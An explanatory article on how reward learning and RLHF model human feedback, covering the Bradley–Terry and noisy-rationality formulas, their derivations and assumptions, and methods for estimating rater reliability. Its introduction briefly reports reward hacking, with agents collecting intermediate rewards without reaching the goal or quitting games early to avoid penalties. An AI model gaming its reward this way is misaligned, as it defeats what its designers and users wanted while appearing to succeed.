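# How reward learning models the quality of human feedback: noisy rationality, bias and their measurement

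## What is reward learning, and where does a model of the person come in?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm uses people's feedback to infer what they want. It builds on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts, such as a robot controller or a chatbot) tries things out, a reward function assigns a number to each outcome or behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, to increase these numbers. Ordinarily a designer writes the reward function by hand. In reward learning, people show, compare, correct or rate behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward function to this feedback. The fitted function is called a reward model and is now usually a neural network.

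Writing the reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to define "scrambled properly" that way. A designer can write a simpler stand-in, but an agent trained on it will often score well without doing what anyone wanted, which is called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of this, including agents that pile up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid penalties.

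Training an agent takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and score. So the person judges a small sample and the reward model scores the rest. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

A person's answer may be a click, a push on a robot arm or a hand on the off switch, none of which is a numerical reward. To infer a reward from the answer, the algorithm needs a human model, which is an assumed probability of each possible answer given what the person wants. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong too, even when the person answered in good faith.

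### Kinds of feedback

The oldest kind is the demonstration. The person performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did (inverse reinforcement learning). This requires someone who can do the task, and few people can steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

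Comparisons require less of the person, who sees two behaviours or reads two answers and picks the better one. This takes only the ability to recognise good work, but each choice carries little information. In a correction, the person intervenes while the system is acting, for instance by pushing a robot arm onto a different path. Stopping the system is even cruder feedback, a single bit given at a particular moment.

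Finally, ratings are scores for one behaviour at a time, say from 1 to 5. Raters have to keep a private scale steady over hundreds of items with nothing to measure against, although their scores look more informative than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Developers of language models have mostly chosen comparisons too. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, common practice is to train on the relative order of answers. Where only ratings exist, a developer can turn them into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on an eight-step scale, developers have often discarded the strength and kept only which answer was preferred.

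### The RLHF pipeline

The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The standard recipe for language models dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT and is roughly as follows.

1. Engineers take a language model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions too.
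2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. This happens over many prompts and many raters.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to those judgements. Usually they take the language model from step 1 and add a small layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and answer.
4. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

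Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, running the later steps at the same time in a loop. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. New comparisons kept arriving while the agent trained, and this kept it from exploiting weak spots in the reward model.

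RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning (step 1 above) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI-written judgements have replaced some of those made by human raters, although he reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It still needs an assumption about how the comparisons were made, and its usual form makes the same assumption as training a reward model does.

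### Turning an answer into evidence

Step 3 is the point at which an answer becomes evidence about reward. A rater preferred answer A to answer B. What should the algorithm conclude about r(A) and r(B), the rewards of the two answers? The usual link between them is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

On the left is the probability that the rater picks A. On the right, only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose A is better by 1. Then the rater chooses A 55% of the time at β = 0.2, 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as β goes to infinity the rater stops making mistakes. (Why anyone should expect people to behave like this is a question of its own, with roots in psychology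 and economics.)

Christiano and colleagues compare the learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In both cases, fitting means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores that answer lower by 1. Training reduces the total penalty, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

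A single click contains no information about *how much* better A is. The human model is used to calculate the size of the gap from how often people disagree. If 73% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap at β = 1 is 1; if 95% do, it is about 3. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rater who sometimes errs can therefore be more informative than one who never does, because flawless choices reveal only the order of the options. The fitted gap also depends on the assumed β. A 95% majority could equally come from a gap of 1 and raters with β = 3, and there is no way to tell the two apart from the votes alone, which makes β hard to estimate.

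β also determines how far one answer should move an algorithm's beliefs. Take an algorithm that considers two possibilities equally likely, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1. One vote for A raises the first possibility to 73% if the algorithm assumes β = 1, and to 95% if it assumes β = 3. Put differently, it takes three agreeing votes at β = 1 to get as far as a single vote at β = 3. An algorithm that assumes too high a β will therefore draw a strong conclusion from what may have been a slip.

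### Every answer as a choice

Most feedback is not a pick between two things on a screen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to treat a great deal of it as a choice all the same. The designer first writes down the set of options the person was choosing from, whether anyone stated them or not. Then the designer says which behaviour of the system each option stands for, since a reward function can score a robot's path but cannot score a shove or a sentence. After that, a many-option version of the same formula applies:

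P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The probability that the person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. This model is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and with two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the best one 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. At β = 3, the person picks the best one 95% of the time.

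The off switch shows what the method adds. Taken by itself, pressing it seems to convey nothing except that the robot should stop. But the person could have done nothing, and chose not to. Pressing the switch stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, while doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to take. The press is therefore a comparison between those two paths, and the planned one lost. Other kinds of feedback work out like this:

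| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Stopping | Switch off, or do nothing | Standing still from that moment, or the planned path |
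| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did (+1), or what the person had expected of it (−1) |

The person sees the whole set of options only in a comparison. In the other rows the designer has to guess the set, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference about the reward. Reasonable designers guess differently. For example, Jeon and colleagues model a person who stops a robot as having two options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the person sees the whole planned path and picks the best moment to cut it off, which gives one option for every time step. The same button press therefore counts as different evidence in the two models.

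A shared model lets the designer compare and combine different kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where a robot must reach a goal and can cross a rug or go around it. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it gives information about the rug but not about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more reward functions, since the person also passed up all the paths that stop short of the goal. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, an algorithm can combine a demonstration, a correction and an emergency stop by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β.

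### Random and systematic error

Noisy rationality allows for random errors, which become rarer as the gap widens. At β = 1, a rater facing a gap of 0.1 is close to guessing, and one facing a gap of 5 errs less than 1% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were purely random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. These errors are random too, since they favour neither option. More data reduces the effect of random errors. If each rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, a majority of nine independent raters picks it about 93% of the time.

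Systematic error, or bias, shifts judgments in one direction. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 point, but B is 2 units longer, and raters unknowingly add 1 point per unit of length. B then looks better by 1 point, so at β = 1 each rater chooses A only 27% of the time. Adding raters makes the result worse, because a majority of nine picks A about 7% of the time, and a majority of a hundred almost certainly picks B. More consistent raters also do worse. At β = 3, with the same bias toward length, each picks A only 5% of the time.

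No non-negative value of β reproduces this pattern. Under the formula, a person picks the better answer at least half the time on average, so if raters choose A only 27% of the time, B must be the better answer. An algorithm that doesn't account for the raters' bias towards length will therefore fit a reward model that scores B higher by 1, and train the language model towards longer answers. The example is invented, but Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data.

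Despite this, most of the field describes the person with β alone. Kaufmann and colleagues introduce it as the precision of the human labeller. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training controllers on partly corrupted human feedback, describes the temperature in its choice formula, the inverse of β, as "intuitively, the human rationality". Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work typically fixed β at 1 or some other value, whatever the type or quality of the feedback. "Feedback quality" in this literature therefore usually means β, and it is an open question how much of the error in human judgement a single number can capture.

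## Why are people modelled as noisily rational, and what does that assume?

The noisy-rationality formula was several decades old before anyone used it to train a robot. Psychologists, statisticians and economists had each arrived at it separately, and they did not all interpret the noise in the same way.

### From psychology to machine learning

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a theory of how people compare two things, such as two weights. Each weight produces an impression of heaviness that varies from moment to moment, and the person picks whichever feels heavier then. Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. When two weights are nearly equal, the curves overlap and the person often picks the wrong one.

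Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive score, and its chance of beating another item is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. An item with a score of 3 therefore beats an item with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Reward learning uses this Bradley–Terry model with each score written as exp(β·r).

Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, started from an axiom instead. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), he assumed that the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who orders fish twice as often as pasta should still do so after the chef adds steak to the menu. It follows that each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing it is that value divided by the total value of all the options.

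The axiom doesn't specify how an option's value depends on its reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that noisy rationality also assumes that value is the exponential of reward. This makes choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. If value were simply equal to reward, a person would choose a reward of 2 over a reward of 1 in 67% of cases, but a reward of 102 over a reward of 101 in barely more than half.

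The economist Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics, where they became a standard way to predict things like how many commuters will take the bus. He wrote in Access Magazine that he had drawn on work by Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In McFadden's account, the probabilities reflect differences in taste. Two commuters who face the same fares choose differently because they want different things, not necessarily because either is making a mistake. Reward learning keeps the formula but usually treats the randomness as error in the pursuit of a single reward. If 73% of raters prefer answer A, an economist could say that the other 27% want something else, while a reward-learning algorithm treats their choices as mistakes.

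Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that demonstrators were optimal. Each demonstration is then a hard constraint, and the algorithm discards any reward function under which some other behaviour would have been better. A single mistake by the demonstrator can therefore permanently eliminate the correct reward function. With a finite β, a mistake only makes the correct function less probable.

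According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups arrived at the exponential formula at about the same time, for different reasons. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum were modelling how people work out each other's goals from their actions. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) wanted to update beliefs about the reward by Bayes' rule, which requires a probability for each demonstration. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used the principle of maximum entropy. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the two-option version to neural-network reward models. They left β out of the formula, which implicitly sets it to 1.

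### Derivation from noisy perception

There are two standard ways to derive the formula. One follows Thurstone and asks what happens when people see the rewards imperfectly. Suppose option c has reward r(c), but the person perceives

u(c) = r(c) + ε(c)

where ε(c) is a random error, drawn separately for every option. The person picks the option with the highest perceived value. Thurstone's errors were normal. To get noisy rationality, the errors must follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, in which the probability that an error is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). A larger β means smaller errors.

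Now suppose that the perceived value of option A happens to be u. A rival c′ loses if its own perceived value is below u, which has probability exp(−exp(−β(u − r(c′)))). Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals, and then by the probability density of A's perceived value at u, gives

β · exp(β·r(A)) · exp(−βu) · exp(−S·exp(−βu))

where S is the sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over all the options, A included. Integrating over every possible u leaves exp(β·r(A)) / S, which is the noisy-rationality formula. For two options there is a shorter route, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare takes: the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, and the logistic curve is the Bradley–Terry model.

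*Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides on transport modelling by Bierlaire, justifies Gumbel-distributed errors by treating each error as the maximum of many unobserved influences, such as mood and experience. The maximum of many small independent influences is approximately Gumbel, while their sum is approximately normal. It is hard to see why the error in judging a chatbot's answer should be a maximum rather than a sum. The MIT lecture gives a more practical reason, since normal errors lead to an integral with no closed form. Gumbel errors give a logistic curve, which avoids the integral and, suitably scaled, stays within about one percentage point of the normal curve.

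A good fit to pairwise votes isn't evidence that raters' errors follow a Gumbel distribution either. Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other error distributions give exactly the same probabilities for choices between pairs.

### Derivation from ignorance

In the other derivation, Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. They model a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, and make no claim about the mental process behind those choices. Here ε is a single number, unlike the random errors above. Many different patterns of choice have the same average shortfall, so the designer still has to decide which one to assume.

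The principle of maximum entropy is to take the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known, since any other would build in information that the designer doesn't have. In this case the designer maximises the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected reward Σ p(c)·r(c) equals the best reward minus ε. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

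−log p(c) − 1 − λ + β·r(c) = 0

where λ and β are the multipliers that enforce the two constraints. Solving for p(c) makes it proportional to exp(β·r(c)), which is noisy rationality again. In this derivation β is whatever number produces the assumed shortfall. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.42 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.05 to β = 3. A shortfall of 1 is what random choice produces, so β is 0, and a person who does even worse than that has a negative β.

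Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and noisy rationality are equivalent holds only for their definition of satisficing, which is based on average reward. Someone who sees options worth 0, 1 and 2 in random order and takes the first worth at least 1 will pick the best and the middle option half the time each, for an average reward of 1.5, and will never pick the worst. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same average, which is the noisily rational one, gives the worst option a 12% chance of being picked.

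The derivation also depends on the designer knowing only the average shortfall. Suppose the designer also knows the average length of the chosen answers. Adding this as a constraint gives a different distribution, proportional to exp(β·r(c) + γ·length(c)), where γ is another multiplier. Maximum entropy therefore justifies noisy rationality as a starting point, but only until someone measures a bias.

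### Practical reasons

The formula is also very convenient. Train (2012), in *Logit*, attributes its popularity in economics to its closed form and to being easy to interpret. There is a single parameter to set, and fitting is easy when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a path's length and its distance from an obstacle. The penalty for an observed choice c is then

log Σ exp(β·r(c′)) − β·r(c)

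which is a convex function of the weights. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so an optimiser that keeps going downhill will not get stuck in a false minimum. Neural-network reward models lose this guarantee, but the penalty is still cheap to compute.

Designers can often ignore even the one parameter, β. Votes alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards, so economists normally set the scale to 1, as *Logit with multiple alternatives* by Bierlaire does. For votes from a single source, this is just a choice of units. The choice matters when an algorithm combines different people or kinds of feedback, because the relative sizes of their β values then determine whose answers count for more.

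Robotics researchers also value the formula because it covers feedback nobody has tried yet. Jeon and colleagues imagine asking a person to mark the best stretch of a robot's path. The options are all the stretches of the required length, each option stands for itself, and the formula gives a probability for every answer. It also handles some of what people leave unsaid. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Treating the instruction as a choice among possible instructions lets the robot infer that the person did not want it to stand still.

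### What the formula assumes

This convenience depends on at least five assumptions about the person, and each of them can fail in ordinary circumstances.

The model assumes that one β fits every person and every question. Suppose half the raters guess, with β = 0, and half are careful, with β = 3. When answer A is better by 1, they choose it 73% of the time overall, almost exactly what a single β of 1 predicts. But when A is better by 3, they choose it only 75% of the time, because half of them are still guessing, while β = 1 predicts 95%. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 for everyone will therefore estimate the gap as 1.1 instead of 3.

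Noisy rationality assumes that raters' error rate depends only on the reward gap, but in practice it also depends on how easy the difference is to see. Imagine two summaries of a medical report, one of which gives the wrong dose. The mistake is serious, but raters who skim might prefer the correct summary only 55% of the time. If two other summaries differ only by one misspelt word, 95% of raters might prefer the correct spelling. At β = 1 the fitted gaps are 0.2 for the dose and 2.9 for the spelling, so the reward model treats the spelling as about fifteen times as important. Christiano and colleagues depart slightly from the assumption that errors depend only on the gap, because they allow for 10% random answers however large the gap is.

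Luce's choice model assumes that log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, which means the odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 73% of the time, the odds of A over C must be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88%. Economists call this Luce's product rule, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the classical justification of the model for two-way choices rests on it. The rule lets a developer score thousands of answers on one scale without comparing every pair. Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed errors, gives 89% for the same chain, so it would be very hard to tell the two models apart from votes like these.

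When raters disagree about what is good, no set of rewards may fit their combined preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle, even though each rater is consistent. *Random Utility Models 2*, a set of lecture slides from Indiana University, makes the same point about groups, which need not follow the formula even when every member does.

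The model assumes that answers are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, which lets an algorithm multiply their probabilities. If one person misreads the instructions and votes for A three times, those votes give no more evidence than one vote. The algorithm still counts them as three independent votes and becomes far too confident in A. The same can happen when different raters make the same mistake because they shared a training session or a misleading example.

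Finally, the model assumes that the designer knows which options the person was choosing from. Even for demonstrations, there are at least two ways to define these options. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all possible paths, while Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a series of choices, one action at a time, because nobody can select a whole path in advance in a world with chance events. Two designers who agree on the options may still list them differently, and under this formula that changes the probabilities.

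### The duplicate problem

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Suppose a person can take two equally good routes to a destination, one to the left of a building and one to the right. Under noisy rationality, each has a probability of 1/2. If a second right-hand route is added half a metre from the existing one and is just as good, each of the three routes has a probability of 1/3. The probability that the person goes right has then risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although neither the person nor the building has changed.

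Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. If commuters divide equally between the car and the bus, painting half the buses red should not change how many people drive. But the formula lowers the car's share from 1/2 to 1/3, as the worked example in Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* shows. This happens because independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of car against blue bus, which were even before there was a red bus, to stay even afterwards.

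The extra probability arises because the Gumbel derivation gives each option its own independent error, so two near-identical buses get two chances to look attractive by luck. Real errors are not independent like this, since a commuter who feels like avoiding buses today will avoid both colours. The University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) trace the problem to this assumption of independent errors. They also show that the assumption lets a firm use data on existing products to predict how often people will buy a new one.

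The problem hardly arises when a rater compares two answers, because those are the only options. It is more serious for demonstrations and corrections, where the options are all the paths a person could have taken, and almost every path has many near copies. It could also affect choices of the best of several answers from one language model, if some of the answers are paraphrases of each other.

### Counting similar options together

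Economists usually repair the model by putting similar options into groups, or nests. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, the commuter in effect chooses between car and bus, and between red and blue within the bus group. The probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^k), where k is between 0 and 1. If the errors for the two buses are unrelated, k is 1 and the probability is 1/3, as before. If the errors are identical, k is 0 and the probability is 1/2. But someone has to define the groups in advance, which is easy for buses and very hard for the paths of a robot arm, because the paths vary continuously.

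Bobu and colleagues replaced the groups with a continuous measure of similarity. They call their model LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". For a finite list of options, and with β left out, it is

P(c) ∝ exp(r(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and s(c, c′) measures how similar two options are in features such as length or distance from an obstacle. The sum in the denominator is large for an option with many near copies. In the building example, the left route resembles only itself, so its weight is 1. The two right-hand routes are nearly identical, so each has a weight of about 1/2, and the person goes left about half the time, as before.

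To test this, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had a left route and a right route of equal length, plus a plainly worse one as an attention check, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group had the same left route and three similar right-hand ones, and 41% of them went left. Noisy rationality had predicted 23%, and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

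The result differed significantly from the prediction of noisy rationality but not from that of LESS. However, the study was small. The group with the extra routes had 37 people, so the sampling error of that 41% is about 8 percentage points. The result casts doubt on the plain formula for choices of this kind, but it falls well short of establishing LESS. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

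The correction also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. If a person demonstrates a path that has many near copies, noisy rationality spreads the probability over all of them, so the demonstration counts for too little, while one with few near copies counts for too much. Bobu and colleagues tested the practical effect with twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody can list every path an arm could take, so the algorithm compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from one sample to the next than noisy rationality did with samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, noisy rationality was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The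 experiment measured only consistency, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

### Should the model be replaced?

LESS corrects only one assumption, but Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to the whole approach in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. They argue that a realistic human model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. People differ in conscientiousness and knowledge, so a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still judge it competently. Context matters because a doctor checking a medical system will probably take more care than someone trying out a phone assistant. People also change during the interaction as they learn what the system can do or get tired.

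This position paper has no experiments and consists mostly of questions for other researchers, including how far a system should trust an individual user. Some of what it calls for would fit inside the existing formula. A designer can give each person a separate β, lower it for difficult questions and let it fall over a long session. But these changes only affect how often people make mistakes. They can't represent a tired rater who starts preferring whichever answer is shorter, because a positive β always makes the better answer the more likely choice.

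Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that the simple model is still used because it keeps learning tractable. They expect more realistic models to make reinforcement learning harder. They also say that earlier attempts to learn people's biases from data had mixed results.

A stronger defence is that the formula can be useful without being true. Ghosal and colleagues report that fitting β to a person's feedback improves the learned reward even when the errors are systematic. When β is fitted to an unreliable person, the algorithm infers less from each answer, which helps whatever the cause of the errors. However, they compare a fitted β with a default β, so their result does not show that a fitted β does as well as a correct description of the bias would.

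The formula can also be part of richer models. The Indiana University slides describe the mixed logit model, which averages the formula over people who weigh the features differently. The mixture does not obey independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though each person in it does. A designer who finds that raters disagree can therefore keep the formula and model the disagreement.

Replacing the formula with a more elaborate model can also make inferences worse. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed noisy rationality and people who followed LESS, and ran both inference methods on each, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations per kind of person. Each method did better on the people it described, so using LESS on noisily rational people gave worse inferences than using the plain formula. A richer model is therefore worth using only where there is evidence that people err in the way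 it describes.

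## How is the quality of a person's feedback estimated?

Noisy rationality represents the quality of a person's feedback as a single number, β. This number can't be estimated by fitting it to the person's answers alone, because those answers are compatible with any positive β.

### The scale problem

In the Bradley–Terry formula, β is always multiplied by the gap between two rewards. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 80% of votes, the product of β and the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap could be 1 and β 1.39, or the gap 2 and β 0.69. Votes on other pairs do not help, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same predictions. β is therefore not identifiable from comparisons, meaning that even unlimited votes would not determine it.

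More flexible models have the same problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that give each answer an average reward and a spread, so that they can represent answers people disagree about. It proves that multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted vote unchanged.

This does no harm when one β applies to every vote, because the designer can set it to 1. But β matters when something else, such as a prior or a bound, fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose a designer only considers reward functions whose rewards for any two answers differ by at most 1. A rater who picks the better answer 95% of the time must then have a β of at least 2.9. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 can't fit these votes, because the highest rate it can predict is 73%.

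β also matters when it differs between people, questions or kinds of feedback, because rescaling the rewards doesn't correct a wrong ratio between two β values.

### Calibration on a known reward

The most direct solution is to ask for feedback on a reward that the experimenter already knows. Ghosal and colleagues give people a reward function for moving around a grid of coloured squares, then collect comparisons or demonstrations that pursue it. The rewards are known, which leaves β as the only unknown. The experimenter chooses the β that maximises the log-likelihood of the answers:

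Σᵢ [ β·r(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β·r(c′)) ]

Here cᵢ is the option the person chose in question i, and the inner sum runs over every option c′ in that question. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero shows that the average reward of the person's choices must equal the average reward the formula predicts. The fitted β therefore measures how much reward the person loses, whatever the reason.

Suppose a rater picks the better answer 80% of the time when the known gap is 1. The estimate is β = 1.39, and the formula then predicts 94% at a gap of 2. If the rater is right only 85% of the time there, those answers alone give β = 0.87, so no single β fits both results. Testing at only one gap would not reveal this problem. With equal numbers of questions at each gap, the maximum-likelihood estimate is β = 1.01, which predicts 73% at the first gap, which is too low, and 88% at the second, which is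 too high.

A rater like this may be inattentive some of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a fixed probability of a random answer as an alternative to β, and Christiano and colleagues used one to allow for mistakes. A rater who guesses on 29% of questions and has β = 2.5 on the rest would score 80% at a gap of 1 and 85% at a gap of 2. Two free parameters will usually fit two results, so testing this explanation requires a result at a third gap. At a gap of 3, it predicts a score of still only about 85%.

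Calibration can also be imprecise with only 20 answers, which is how many Ghosal and colleagues collected for each kind of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 comparisons right when the two options' rewards differ by 1, the estimate of β is 1.39, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5. If the rater gets all 20 right, the estimate is infinite, because raising β always improves the fit.

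A bigger problem is that the experimenter has to get someone to adopt a chosen reward, or "incept" it, as Ghosal and colleagues put it. They note that this has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere. Giving a rater a complete known reward for essays is much harder than telling someone that red squares lose them two points. A person who pursues an assigned goal carefully may also be careless about their own. The β fitted for one assigned goal may not even apply to another. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the fitted value stayed about the same across reward functions for short-sighted simulated people but varied for over-optimistic ones.

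Crowdsourcing platforms use a cheaper version of calibration. They mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and check each rater's answers to them. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, object that gold questions cost money and are unavailable for many tasks. Gold questions are also usually easy. In one dataset where raters judged which of two faces was older, the gold questions were pairs with a large age difference. A rater can pass such a test and still guess on close pairs.

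Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead fit β to ordinary feedback by averaging over all the reward functions they consider possible. The designer's prior then fixes the scale, so a poor prior gives a poor estimate of β.

The designer can also add absolute judgements by asking people whether each answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent, then placing these two thresholds at 0 and 1 on the reward scale. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, its average reward is 1 and its spread (standard deviation) is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two such thresholds are enough to determine the average and spread for every answer. This requires everyone to mean the same thing by "excellent". Existing datasets often lack such labels,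 so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and AI judges, whose errors can affect the result. They interpret the spread as diversity of preferences, so it doesn't measure any one rater's reliability.

### Comparing raters with each other

A designer can estimate how reliable raters are relative to each other without knowing the reward. Suppose two raters want the same thing and vote many times on the same pair of answers. One picks answer A 80% of the time and the other picks it 60% of the time. The logarithms of their odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and each equals the rater's β times the same unknown gap in reward between the answers. Dividing the first by the second cancels the gap and gives the ratio of the βs, so the more consistent rater's β is 3.4 times the other's. One vote from this rater should therefore count as much as 3.4 votes from the other when deciding which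 answer is better.

*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to estimate rewards and relative β values together, without calibration data. The method depends on the raters sharing one set of rewards. If one rater likes brief answers and everyone else likes thorough ones, that rater's votes will look like noise or even sabotage.

Crowdsourcing researchers worked on the same problem earlier. In 2013, Xi Chen and colleagues published Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a reliability η instead of a β:

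P(A over B) = η·σ(g) + (1 − η)·σ(−g)

Here g is the reward gap and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With probability η the rater votes according to the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise as if the rewards were reversed. A rater with η = 1/2 is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the reward gap.

The two models' predictions differ most on easy questions. Under Crowd-BT, a rater with η = 0.9 is never more than 90% accurate, however obvious the answer, while under noisy rationality the accuracy of any rater with a positive β approaches 100% as the gap between the two answers grows. For η above 1/2, Crowd-BT is equivalent to guessing at random on a fraction 2(1 − η) of questions, so η = 0.95 amounts to 10% random answers. Real raters presumably differ both in how often they pay attention, which η represents, and in how well they can tell two answers apart, which β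 represents.

Shejole and colleagues give each rater a β between −1, for one who deliberately answers wrongly, and 1, for an ideal rater. Their algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between solving for the rewards with every β fixed and updating each rater's β with the rewards fixed, according to how well that rater's votes match them. To deal with the scale problem, it rescales the rewards to a standard size after each round and adjusts the β values to compensate. Because β can be negative, flipping the sign of every β and every reward also leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so only the assumption that most raters mean well rules out the reversed ranking.

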